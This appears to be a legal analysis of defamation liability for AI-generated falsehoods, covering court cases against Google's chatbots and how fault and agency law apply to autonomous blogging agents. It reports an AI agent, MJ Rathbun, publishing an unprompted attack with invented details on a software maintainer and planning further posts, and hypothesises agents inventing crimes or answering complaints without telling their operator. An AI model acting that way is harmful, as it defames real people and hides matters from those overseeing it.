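Anyone who repeats a defamatory statement can be liable as if they had made it themselves, and naming the source is usually no defence. The plaintiff must still prove that the repeater was at fault. Quinn Emanuel expects this to be easier against people who repeat an AI's falsehoods than in ordinary cases, because there will be a record of what they asked, what the AI answered and what they did next. The original publisher may also have to pay for harm from repetition that it could have expected, such as search engines picking up an operator's post on the open web.

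An ordinary search result shows a link to a post and perhaps an extract in the original words, while an AI summary is new text. Browning argues that Google might not be liable for linking to an article that falsely accuses someone of murder, but would be if its AI created an accusation that the article did not contain. This doesn't cover the situation the roofer is most likely to face, in which a search company's AI summary accurately restates, in new words, an accusation that another company's agent made up. In the United States, the search company's liability in that situation will depend largely on Section 230.

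An AI may also change a claim while repeating it. Shambaugh had wondered how another AI would interpret the attack after finding it online. On The Shamblog, he described the invented quotations in Ars Technica as an early answer, since a second AI had produced false material about him while a journalist was covering the first AI's attack. If an AI adds a new accusation, the roofer has a new statement to sue over and possibly a new defendant.

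The timing of publication matters because defamation claims have short deadlines, often one or two years. Most American states treat a web post as published once, on the day it goes up, however long it stays online. Courts generally don't count a bare link to an old post as a new publication either. But an agent that blogs about its work can easily produce new publications without being told to. MJ Rathbun published a log on the same date as the attack, in which it repeated the claims about ego and insecurity and wrote that it had made the attack "a permanent public record". It also listed documenting "future incidents" among its next steps. A victim who got the first post taken down would still have had to deal with the second.

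## Fault when no human knew what the agent would write

In an American court, the roofer would usually have to prove negligence, while a public figure would have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual civil test of more likely than not. English law mostly imposes liability without fault.

Negligence depends on what the defendant did or failed to do, while actual malice depends on what someone believed when the statement was published. Even gross carelessness doesn't amount to actual malice. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court required evidence that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement.

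If the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that a particular person in it had the state of mind required for actual malice. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which concerned errors in an advertisement. News stories in the Times's own files would have exposed the errors, but the Court held that having those stories on file did not mean the newspaper knew the advertisement was false. The plaintiff had to prove actual malice on the part of the people responsible for publishing it.

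The actual malice requirement is a serious obstacle for plaintiffs when an agent writes the text. A reporter who invented a fraud conviction would plainly have acted with actual malice. If an agent invents one and the website owner never reads the sentence, the owner has no belief about whether it is true. The law does not recognise the agent as having a mind, so there may be nobody whose knowledge could establish actual malice.

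A victim's status can therefore decide the case. An operator might argue that Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, was a public figure within open-source software. But the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot create their own defence by making someone a public figure through the defamation, and much of the attention Shambaugh received came from the agent's attack.

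### Knowledge that begins with a complaint

The most developed proposal for establishing fault in these cases relies on notifying the AI company. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed that a company should face liability if someone tells it that its model is producing a specific false accusation and it fails to take reasonable steps to block that accusation. The complaint makes someone at the company aware of the statement, so if the model keeps repeating it, the victim can argue that the company is publishing something it knows to be false.

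The proposal works within the existing actual malice rule. It also helps private plaintiffs, who often need to prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages. Volokh would also let private figures who can prove actual losses bring negligence claims over a model's design, for example if the company could have checked whether quotations in the output were real.

Blocking is technically possible but can be crude. In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that it broke off conversations when it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. The filter blocked that claim, but it also blocked everything else ChatGPT might have said about anyone named Brian Hood.

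Complaints can also be false. A roofer who did have a fraud conviction could write the same angry letter, and American courts do not expect publishers to believe every denial, so a bare "this is untrue" may not give the recipient knowledge that the accusation is false. The innocent roofer would do better to attach a court search showing no conviction, since an operator who read it and left the accusation in place would struggle to say he still believed it.

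### Starbuck v. Google

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* is the fullest judicial treatment so far of complaints as evidence of actual malice. Adams (2026), a Delaware judge, denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July. The facts below are Starbuck's version of events, which the judge had to accept as true at this stage.

Starbuck first complained in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google had by then merged Bard into its newer Gemini system. Starbuck sent written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and both reached Google's legal department.

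He sued over 22 outputs dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025. They included claims that he had committed sexual assault, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and shot a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of the claims were true. For its motion, it also assumed that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling did not decide that question.

For the purposes of the motion, both sides also accepted that Starbuck was a public figure. Google argued that he had not shown what his notices said, and that they had gone to lawyers rather than to the engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams answered that the notices might have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who police Google's AI, who might then have done nothing. The judge also declined to assume that the legal department had no responsibility for the outputs, noting how little case law there is on attributing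 actual malice when the alleged defamer is an AI.

The word "might" matters because Delaware's pleading standard is unusually lenient. A claim survives if success is reasonably conceivable, which the opinion equates with possible rather than probable. Federal courts require more, that the claim be plausible. To win at trial, Starbuck will have to prove what the notices said, who read them and what those people believed.

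The dates suggest that this will be harder for some outputs than others. The first outputs came two days after the second notice, which left little time to fix anything. On four occasions between 15 and 27 August, Google's AI repeated the false claim that Starbuck took part in the January 2021 Capitol riot. If his notices mentioned that claim, Volokh's theory fits those repetitions well. It fits the shooting story less well if that story first appeared in October, because someone who knows that an AI has invented one crime still can't predict which crime it will invent next.

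Starbuck also relied on what Google's AI said about itself. It had allegedly "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe an AI that he himself said constantly lied about him. Adams allowed both allegations to stand for now because the AI could conceivably track its users and understand its own design.

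That reading is generous, because a chatbot ordinarily has no access to records of what it told other users and can invent a precise number as easily as a criminal conviction. Company records would be much better evidence on both points. Even if the confession of bias were reliable, it would be evidence that people at Google had designed the system to defame Starbuck, not a reason to count the AI's own state of mind as Google's.

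Google's other arguments also failed at this stage. Google said that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs, but the judge inferred that someone else had received them, based on the alleged 2.8 million users and on two people who had asked Starbuck about the accusations. The effect of Google's disclaimers cannot be decided until there is evidence of who saw them. Google also argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires actual damage, and the judge found his allegations of emotional distress sufficient.

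The ruling applies only partly to agents. If the website owner received a letter about the roofer and his agent then repeated the accusation in a new post, the roofer could rely on the letter much as Starbuck relies on his notices. It would also be easier to find the responsible person in a one-man business than at Google. But Google ran the system that kept producing the statements, so it could act on a complaint. With an agent, a model developer that receives a complaint may control neither the website nor the agent's instructions.

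### Keene and Wolf River

*Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois, has clearer evidence that a company knew of a mistake. James Keene worked as an FBI informant against the suspected serial killer Larry Hall, and his memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length from Judge Thomas Durkin's order of 14 September 2026 in the case. Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The AI appears to have confused him with Hall.

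The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the statements. Keene complained on 27 and 31 May 2025, and again after 27 June. Each time, he says, Google apologised and attributed the statements to an error by its AI.

Durkin let the case proceed on three of the four summaries, but not on the one that said Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking". Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, though a court later expunged the conviction. Google argued that readers of the other three could have checked the linked page, but Durkin thought many ordinary users would have no reason to. He distinguished *Walters v. OpenAI* because someone typing a name into Google expects facts and has not had the warning signs that Riehl had. Readers of an agent's blog post are closer to Google's users than to Riehl, particularly if the post cites sources.

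According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice. His amended complaint of 14 October alleges that false summaries continued until late September 2026. It alleges that one in June 2026, about a year after his complaints, again said he was in a North Carolina prison for life.

If Keene can prove this, Google will struggle to claim that nobody there knew, because an apology shows that an employee accepted the statement was wrong. He would still have to connect that employee's knowledge to the people responsible for AI Overviews, who may work in a different department and may never have seen his complaint. He may also need to treat the newer accusations separately, because telling Google that he is not a murderer would not have alerted it that he was never a "drug-dealing kingpin",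 as the amended complaint says a later summary described him.

Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, may have an easier standard to meet because, as a local contractor, it would probably count as a private figure and need to prove only negligence. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said Google searches had described the invented lawsuit as a settled case over deceptive sales practices.

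Much of the litigation has concerned which court should hear the case. Wolf River served its complaint in March 2025 with a letter that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, according to Reason (2026). Google tried to move the suit to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that it had acted too late and sent the case back to state court. No ruling on fault appears to have been reported since.

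No American court had awarded damages in a defamation suit over an AI chatbot as of late 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That still seems true in December 2026. The recent rulings have let plaintiffs look for evidence of fault, but that evidence has not been tested at trial.

### When an agent posts once and moves on

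Notice of a false claim is more useful against a chatbot than against an agent. A chatbot generates its answer again for each user, so a complaint about one answer can affect later ones. The agent published its accusation against the roofer once. By the time she finds it, the agent may have moved on to other subjects, and a complaint would then have no later statement about her to prevent.

Actual malice normally depends on what the operator knew on the day of publication, and her later complaint can't change that. Keeping the post online doesn't usually count as publishing it again. Volokh's proposal therefore does little to help her with the harm the original post has already done.

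A refusal to remove the post may still help her. Adams notes that courts have sometimes inferred actual malice from a refusal to retract, on the theory that someone who won't correct a falsehood may not have cared about the truth in the first place. That inference is weak when the operator had never seen the post before the complaint, because his later refusal is little evidence of his earlier state of mind. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court found the Times's failure to retract insufficient on the facts to show actual malice and left open whether such a failure could ever be enough.

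She could also argue that the operator became responsible for the post when he learned of it and kept it up. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court held that a tavern owner could be liable for leaving a defamatory message about a woman on the wall of the men's toilet after her husband called to demand its removal. The operator has at least as much control over his blog as the tavern owner had over the wall, which supports the comparison. But courts have been wary of using this idea to get around the rule that a web post is published only once.

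The roofer's position improves if the agent writes about her again. Many agents keep a memory of their work, and one that has recorded her as a fraudster may repeat the accusation in a later article about choosing a contractor, which would be a new publication. If the operator had read her evidence and done nothing to correct the agent's memory or stop it from naming her, he would be in much the same position as a company that failed to block a chatbot from repeating a falsehood.

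The complaint also has to reach a human. MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have told the agent to answer comments itself. If the website owner did the same with his email, the agent might read the roofer's evidence, apologise to her and never tell him. A court could reasonably find that he had received her message, since he chose to have the agent handle his email. That could help her prove negligence, but actual malice would be harder to prove because it depends on what he actually believed.

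Suppose instead that the agent libels a different tradesperson each week. If a roofer complains, the operator has notice that the post about her is false, but not that a later post about a plumber is false. He also has notice that his agent invents convictions, and the plumber could use the complaint as evidence that he was careless, or perhaps reckless, to let the agent keep posting.

### Careless and reckless deployment

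Under the plumber's argument, fault depends on how the operator set up and ran the agent, rather than on what he knew about a sentence. In a negligence claim, it helps the plaintiff that nobody read the post, because she can argue that a careful person would have read drafts that named people, or made the agent check accusations of crime against court records.

Lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if he failed to take a precaution whose burden (*B*) was less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose one in every 200 of the agent's posts about tradespeople contains a false accusation, and each accusation costs its victim $20,000. The expected loss is $100 a post. If reading a draft takes five minutes and would catch the problem, the operator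 should probably read it. He could read only the posts that name someone and let others, such as posts about gutter maintenance, go out unread.

These numbers are made up. A real plaintiff would need evidence, which Walters failed to offer. The roofer may find it hard to get, because people have run agents for only a short time and there is no settled practice to compare the operator's conduct with. She would probably need an expert to explain which safeguards were available and what they cost.

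The plaintiff only has to identify a reasonable step that this operator skipped. She doesn't have to argue that nobody should use the technology, unlike Walters, who objected to the release of ChatGPT itself.

A public figure must prove recklessness from the same facts. The Supreme Court's test for recklessness concerns doubts about the published statement, and the Court has described the required state of mind as a high degree of awareness that the statement is probably false. This differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, under which a man who fires a gun into a crowd is reckless even if he doesn't know whom he will hit, and an operator who lets an unreliable agent write about strangers would be reckless about all of them.

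The agent's error rate could matter a lot under that test. If the operator believes one accusation in 50 is false, he can honestly think any particular accusation is probably true. He may be careless to publish it unread, but he doesn't have the required doubt. But if he has seen the agent invent most of the criminal records it reports, he has reason to think the next one is probably false before he knows whom it will name. No court appears to have decided whether an expectation about a class of statements can satisfy the test for each statement in it.

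*St. Amant* offers the plaintiff some support. The Court said that a publisher could hardly claim good faith if a story rested entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, and a model known to invent convictions is arguably no better a source. But the publisher in that example has heard the caller's story and can tell how weak it is, while the operator hasn't seen what the agent wrote.

In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Court accepted that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. The newspaper had not interviewed a key witness or listened to a tape that might have disproved its story. Under this rule, an operator who stopped reading drafts because he kept finding false accusations in them would be at serious risk of a finding of actual malice. An operator who never read any drafts might be safer, which gives operators an incentive not to read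 them.

### Information inside the software

Suppose the agent's log shows that it searched the court records, found no conviction for the roofer, and then wrote that she had one. If a reporter's notebook showed the same sequence, a jury could easily find actual malice. The roofer might argue that the operator should be treated as knowing whatever his software recorded.

*Sullivan* is a precedent against her, because the Court did not count accurate stories in the newspaper's files as the newspaper's knowledge. Her case differs because the agent retrieved the court record minutes before it wrote the post, whereas nobody at the Times had consulted those files. But the rule requires a responsible person to have had the relevant state of mind, and the agent's log does not show that anyone did. The log would be more useful for proving negligence, since it shows that a simple comparison between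 the search result and the draft would have caught the error.

Courts will also have to be careful with evidence that proves actual malice in humans. Adams counted in Starbuck's favour the allegation that Google's AI fabricated its sources, because courts have treated fabrication as a sign of actual malice. That makes sense for a human, because someone who makes up a source knows that it isn't real. But a language model can produce a fake citation by the same process that produces a real one, without any person knowing which it is. The model's fabrication is evidence of a human's state of mind only if someone designed the model to fabricate, or knew that it did and let it continue.

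Treating software's information as its owner's knowledge would allow a finding of fault even when no human knew the claim was false, but it could make liability too broad. A model trained on accurate court records can still produce a false accusation. If everything in its training data counted as known, almost any error about a recorded fact would be treated as a knowing falsehood, and the operator would face something close to strict liability. A rule limited to what the agent retrieved for the particular post would be more defensible, though it would still substitute a machine's record for a human state of mind.

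### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems don't have intentions, the law should apply objective standards to them. A court could presume that an AI intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, or it could ask whether the people and companies behind the AI took reasonable care to reduce the risk. In either case, those people and companies are responsible for the harm.

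Their argument is partly that people who replace a human worker with an AI shouldn't owe less care, because that would be unfair to people who still use human workers. The website owner could have hired a freelancer to write about local tradespeople, and a freelancer who invented a conviction would have had a guilty state of mind. If the agent's lack of one protects the owner, he has gained a legal advantage by removing the only person who might have known the claim was false.

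This changes little for the roofer, since negligence is already an objective standard. It would change much more for a public figure, because the First Amendment requires actual malice in those cases and state courts can't replace that standard with reasonable care on their own. The Supreme Court also shows no immediate sign of loosening the rule. When the Court declined to hear Dershowitz's appeal, Techdirt's *actual malice* noted renewed criticism of the standard only from Justice Clarence Thomas.

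A public figure could argue that the rule shouldn't cover text that no human wrote or read. The Court adopted it so that people would not keep quiet about public affairs for fear of being sued over an honest mistake, and an agent has no such fear. But its operator does. Someone who uses an agent to report on city council meetings might shut it down if every error about a council member could lead to a negligence suit, and readers would lose the accurate reports along with the false ones. That is a good reason to keep some protection for the operator, but a weaker reason to give him more than a newspaper gets when its reporter knowingly invents a story and no editor finds out.

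## Vicarious liability for software

A newspaper can be liable for a reporter's fabrication even if no editor knew about it. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a Cleveland reporter wrote about the family of a man who had died in a bridge collapse, and implied that he had met the man's widow, though she had not been at home. The family sued for false light, a privacy claim closely related to defamation, and the jury had to find that the falsehoods were knowing or reckless. The US Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the newspaper's publisher because the reporter had written the article as part of his job.

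Vicarious liability can make an employer pay for a defamatory report even if only the reporter knew it was false. If an AI agent could take the reporter's place, a victim would not need to prove that the agent's operator knew anything about the post.

### A press officer's invented claim

Suppose two moving companies compete in the same town. One company's press officer makes up a claim that police are investigating the other for stealing customers' furniture, and publishes it on her company's blog.

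To decide whether her employer must pay, an American court would probably consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. The press officer is an agent in this sense. The main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) and in a summary by Open Casebook. Section 7.03 brings together the grounds on which a principal may be liable for an agent's *tort*, meaning a civil wrong such as defamation or careless driving. Three of them matter here:

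- Under section 7.07, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, which includes doing assigned work.
- Under section 7.04, a principal is liable for a tort that the agent had actual authority to commit, or that the principal ratified afterwards. An agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act that way.
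- Under section 7.08, a principal is liable if the agent commits the tort through apparent authority. This means that outsiders reasonably believe she is acting for the principal, because of something the principal has said or done.

The Restatement classifies liability under section 7.04 as direct, because the principal chose or adopted the conduct, and liability under the other two sections as vicarious.

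The moving company would be liable under section 7.07, even though nobody asked the press officer to lie. Writing for the blog is her job, and she invented the investigation to win customers for her employer.

Suppose the staff handbook forbids any mention of competitors. The employee has broken her duty under section 8.09 to follow lawful instructions, and the company could dismiss her. She also had no actual authority, because she couldn't reasonably have believed the company wanted the post. But the company would still be liable under section 7.07, because doing assigned work in a forbidden way normally still counts as doing assigned work. Otherwise an employer could escape liability by banning all torts in its handbook.

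The moving company has a better defence if its press officer was pursuing an "independent course of conduct" not intended to serve any purpose of her employer. The Arizona Supreme Court adopted this test in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012). In *T. Brenden v. City of Billings*, a Montana city used a similar argument against a defamation claim, describing the man responsible as a rogue employee acting entirely for his own benefit. The moving company could make the same argument if its press officer had posted the accusation late at night from her personal account because of a private grudge against the rival's owner.

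If she had posted it on the company's blog, the company might be liable despite her grudge. Readers would reasonably believe she was writing for her employer, which had given her the login, so Section 7.08 would apply whatever her motive.

A company that did not authorise the post can ratify it by adopting it later. If a director discovers that the accusation is false but has the sales team send the post to customers anyway, the company is liable as if it had authorised the post from the start. A director who never noticed the post has not ratified it, because ratification generally requires knowledge of the material facts.

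### Why an AI agent does not fit

Now suppose the company has no press officer. It gives an AI agent the login to its blog and tells it to promote the company, and the agent posts the same invented claim.

None of the three rules applies as written, because each requires the agent to be a person. Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that section 1.04 of the Restatement defines "person" to cover individuals, governments, and organisations or other entities that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. The Restatement's commentary excludes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and puts animals in the same category. Powell describes two of the cases it cites, one in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon in an armed robbery and one which held that a dog could not be sued.

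A person needs little legal capacity to act as an agent. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, explain that a child who is too young to be bound by her own contracts can still make one that binds her parent, as long as she understands what she is doing. In the Restatement's example, a child whose parent lets her shop online can be the parent's agent, but the computer she uses can't, "because it is not a person".

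Several of the rules also depend on the agent's state of mind. An agent must consent to the relationship, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and the scope of employment depends partly on what the agent intends. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) concludes that software built on language models cannot yet form a genuine agency relationship because it can't consent.

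A court could get around some of this by asking what a reasonable person in the AI agent's position would have believed. The lack of a wrongdoer is a harder problem, because vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong that another has committed. The press officer lied about the rival, so her employer can be held liable. American defamation law generally requires fault, and the law doesn't treat software as capable of it.

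Section 7.04 can make a principal liable for the act of an innocent authorised agent if the principal would have committed a tort by doing the same thing. Suppose a company director knows an accusation against a rival is false and gives it to an unsuspecting press officer to post. The press officer did nothing wrong, but the company is liable because the director was at fault. If the director had dictated the lie to an AI agent instead, the rival could sue the company for its own publication without relying on agency law.

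The commentary says only that programs are instruments "at present", and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that this wording allows for a different rule as technology advances. It also points out that the Restatement supports its position with a single article and ignores earlier scholarship on the other side. Powell argues that autonomous systems should already count as persons under agency law. The Restatement can fairly be criticized because it seems to have been written with fixed-rule programs in mind, and an AI agent can now write and publish an accusation nobody asked for.

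But legal personhood doesn't depend on sophistication alone. The law treats a shell company with no staff as a person, but not a clever dog. States that deny AI personhood by statute have also ruled out Powell's direct route. Powell's alternative is to put a limited liability company under the software's control, so that the company is the legal person. The rival could then sue the company, but it might have no money, and the arrangement wouldn't make the software capable of knowing that a statement is false.

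Ordinary agency law still applies when the operator hires a marketing firm that uses an AI agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells recruitment software, was acting as an agent of the employers who used it. The alleged agent was Workday, a legal person, and not its software, so that reasoning doesn't help the rival if the moving company runs the AI agent itself.

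### Treating the AI agent as an instrument

If an AI agent is a tool, the simplest conclusion is that its acts count as its user's. Seng and Tan argue that the law should treat software as an extension of its user's own acts, which makes it unnecessary to call the software a legal agent. The Restatement's commentary supports them by treating a program's malfunction like that of any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated it. On this view, the moving company published the accusation just as it would have with a printing press.

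A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recounts how the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this. That reasoning applies well to AI agents, because an operator can't blame its blogging software any more than an airline can blame its chatbot. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and Air Canada lost because the tribunal found that the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

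The instrument theory therefore only partly solves the problem in American defamation law. It makes the moving company the publisher, but doesn't establish that the company was negligent or knew the claim was false. Seng and Tan apply the theory to both contracts and torts, but it works better for contracts. If the company's software orders 500 packing crates, the company will usually have to pay for them whether or not it was careless. In an American libel suit, carelessness may be the main issue. The theory would help a plaintiff more in England, where libel mostly doesn't require fault.

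The AI agent's post can therefore be the company's own act without anyone having committed a legal wrong. If the company took reasonable care, it was not at fault for publishing the damaging falsehood, and the rival may have no claim against it. If a press officer had written the same post, the company would have had to pay damages, however carefully it had chosen and trained her. Laws such as California's AB 316, which bar the defence that an AI acted autonomously, don't remove this difference, because barring that defence doesn't establish that the company was at fault.

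How often the difference matters will depend on what courts expect of a careful operator. If reasonable care includes reading any post that accuses a named business of a crime, a company that let such a post go out unread was itself negligent. Vicarious liability would matter much more if the company had checked the post properly and still missed the error. It would also matter if the rival were a public figure, because there would be no press officer whose knowledge that the claim was false could establish actual malice.

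### Extending the doctrine by analogy

Courts could close this gap by treating an AI agent like an employee. Dalley gives a good reason to do so in *A Theory of Agency Law*, though she writes about human agents. Agency law allows people to act through others and ensures that they don't escape the consequences. The moving company gains customers when its AI agent writes persuasive posts, so it arguably should also pay when one is defamatory.

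Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* is more cautious. It uses agency law as a way of thinking about AI agents and doesn't argue that the law's rules apply to them directly. It finds section 7.04 and the separate rule on negligent supervision useful guides to when operators should be liable. But it also warns that using agency law naively could reward operators for giving up control. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who argues that a principal's liability depends on its degree of control over the agent, so operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

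That could happen if courts compared AI agents to independent contractors, whose clients usually aren't liable for their torts. It is less likely if they use the Restatement's definition of an employee, which covers anyone whose work the principal controls or has the *right* to control. The moving company can rewrite the AI agent's instructions, take away its login or switch it off at any time. Few employers have that much power over a human worker, and the company would have it even if it never used it.

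Under this analogy, inventing the police investigation falls easily within the scope of employment. The company told the AI agent to promote its business, and disparaging a competitor is a common, though disreputable, way to do that.

A company's instructions to its AI agent may not protect it from liability. Suppose it had told the agent never to mention competitors. If the court treats the agent like an employee, that instruction is no more of a defence than a rule in a staff handbook. But if the court treats the agent as a tool, the instruction is evidence that the company took care, and might help it avoid liability. A company that took no other precaution would therefore prefer the court to treat its agent as a tool.

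It is harder to say when an AI agent has left the scope of its work. Suppose it advertises the moving company on a local forum, a moderator deletes the ad, and the AI agent publishes a post accusing the moderator of taking bribes. If the press officer had done this, the court would ask whether she was trying to help her employer or was just angry. *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine* describes this motive test as the dominant one in the United States. The test gives no sensible answer for software without motives, because one side could argue that nothing the AI agent does is intended to serve the company, and the other could argue that it has no private purposes to pursue instead.

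The same article proposes asking whether the employment relationship foreseeably created the risk. A court could apply this test to an AI agent without guessing at its motives, by asking whether giving software a goal, a blog and little supervision made it more likely to attack people who got in its way. That risk has been easier to foresee since MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh.

Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits AI agents, because their behaviour is so unpredictable. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how precisely a court describes it. Nobody at the moving company could have predicted an accusation of bribery against that particular moderator. But language models are widely known to make things up, and an operator who lets one publish without reading its output first can expect some of what it makes up to be about people.

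Apparent authority is easier to apply to software because it depends on what readers believe. The company's name is at the top of the blog and the company supplied the login, so a reader would naturally take the post as the company's statement. The doctrine wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun posted under its own name and readers had no reason to think it spoke for anyone in particular.

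Ratification also depends on humans, because the company must know the facts and adopt the post. If the director learned that the AI agent had invented the accusation and still sent the post to customers, he would have done what he did in the press officer's case. The rival would hardly need to argue ratification, though, because sending the post out again is a new publication by someone who knows it is false. Ratification would be more useful if the director had publicly endorsed the original post without repeating the accusation. Even then, the company would argue that a principal can ratify only a person's act, and that software is not a person.

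### Fault that belongs to nobody

The analogy still doesn't establish the fault that American defamation law requires. A court might ask whether a human who did what the AI agent did would have been negligent. A press officer who invented a police investigation would have been negligent, and the court could hold the company responsible for that hypothetical negligence.

The company would have a serious constitutional objection under *Gertz*, at least where the statement concerns a public matter. If it had taken every reasonable precaution, it could argue that the court was imposing liability without fault and inventing an employee to hide this. The rival could reply that a blameless employer already pays damages for its press officer's lies, and that courts don't think this violates *Gertz*.

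The company has the stronger argument under current law, because in the press officer's case a person was at fault. The rival could still have a case, because a state might try to define fault for private plaintiffs by comparing the AI agent's conduct with that of a careful human. No American court appears to have ruled on such a standard.

Desai and Riedl object to the comparison with humans more generally. They worry that treating software as a person would lead to legal rights for software and liability shields for the people behind it. They also point out that agency law disciplines human agents partly through the threat of lawsuits and lost pay, which does not deter a program.

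The first objection is stronger against Powell's proposal than against vicarious liability, because an employee is also a separate legal person, and this has never protected her employer. The second is correct, but liability would be meant to influence the company, which does care about losing money.

Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They find that software, unlike a human agent, can be required to report information to its user "with little room to disobey". They also favour limits built into the interfaces through which an AI agent uses other services. The moving company could, for example, give its AI agent a blog account that can save drafts but can't publish them. This would have kept the false accusation from being published, which a written instruction might not have done. But such limits don't settle who should pay when a company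 gives its AI agent full access.

### Dogs, explosives and AI agents

Since the Restatement groups programs with animals, courts might borrow the rules on dangerous animals. Under the traditional common-law rule, an owner who knows that his dog bites is liable for the next bite, however careful he was. By analogy, an operator who knows that its AI agent invents accusations would be liable for the next one. The rival wouldn't have to show that anyone knew about the false claim of a police investigation, or treat the software as having a guilty mind.

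The law also imposes liability without fault for some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, that pose a serious risk even when everyone takes care. Language models still make errors despite their developers' efforts. But this rule generally excludes activities in common use, and many businesses now use AI to write.

Neither rule fits defamation well. Both mainly cover physical injury, and courts would have to extend them to reputational harm. *Gertz* is again an obstacle, because the appeal of these rules is that the plaintiff doesn't have to prove fault. An AI agent's earlier fabrications can still be evidence of its operator's negligence, but that doesn't require a special rule about animals.

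### Developers as shadow principals

So far the moving company has been the AI agent's only possible principal. But Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that developers continue to influence what an AI agent does while it appears to act only for its user. Lee calls these developers "shadow principals" and describes their influence as persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete. Lee thinks existing agency law has no good way to deal with them but could be adapted to do so.

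The moving company's AI agent is an example of Lee's point. The model developer decided how readily the model makes unsupported claims, and could change this overnight with an update if the model runs on its servers. The framework developer wrote the default instructions and may have set the agent to publish without approval by default. The moving company may know little about these decisions, and the blog's readers know nothing about them.

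*AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape an AI agent's behaviour, which doesn't fit agency law's model of one principal and one agent. Section 3.16 of the Restatement does allow two or more people to appoint an agent jointly. But the moving company and the model developer haven't appointed anyone together, and may never have had any contact beyond standard terms.

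Influence alone also doesn't make someone a principal, because the agent must act on the principal's behalf and subject to its control. A business school may have taught the press officer everything she knows about marketing, but she doesn't write for the school. The comparison slightly favors developers, since a developer can change an AI agent's behavior after it starts work and a school can't do the same with a former student. But the AI agent wrote about the rival to win business for the moving company, and the developer had no interest in which company got more customers.

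Lee's argument is therefore more persuasive as a description of how AI agents work than as a reason to hold developers vicariously liable for this post. The case for liability would be much stronger if a developer steered the AI agent for its own benefit. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) used the term "shadow principals" a few months before Lee and included platform providers and advertisers whose aims an AI agent might reflect. Suppose a national moving chain paid the model developer to make its model speak badly of small local firms. When the AI agent then accused the rival of theft, it would serve the developer's purposes as well as the operator's, and the developer would look much more like a principal in the ordinary sense.

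## The operator's own instructions, supervision and response

Shambaugh could sue MJ Rathbun's operator without arguing that an AI agent is anyone's employee, because people are directly liable for their own part in a publication. He would still need to identify a false statement of fact, and the strongest candidates are the accusation of hypocrisy and the invented personal details.

Publication doesn't require the operator to have intended that particular post. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Existing Duty Not to Continue Displaying Posts on Physical Property* quotes section 577(1) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which a person can publish a statement "intentionally or by a negligent act". MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to set up a website and blog often, so the operator would have trouble disputing publication, and fault is the harder issue.

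### Ordering the attack

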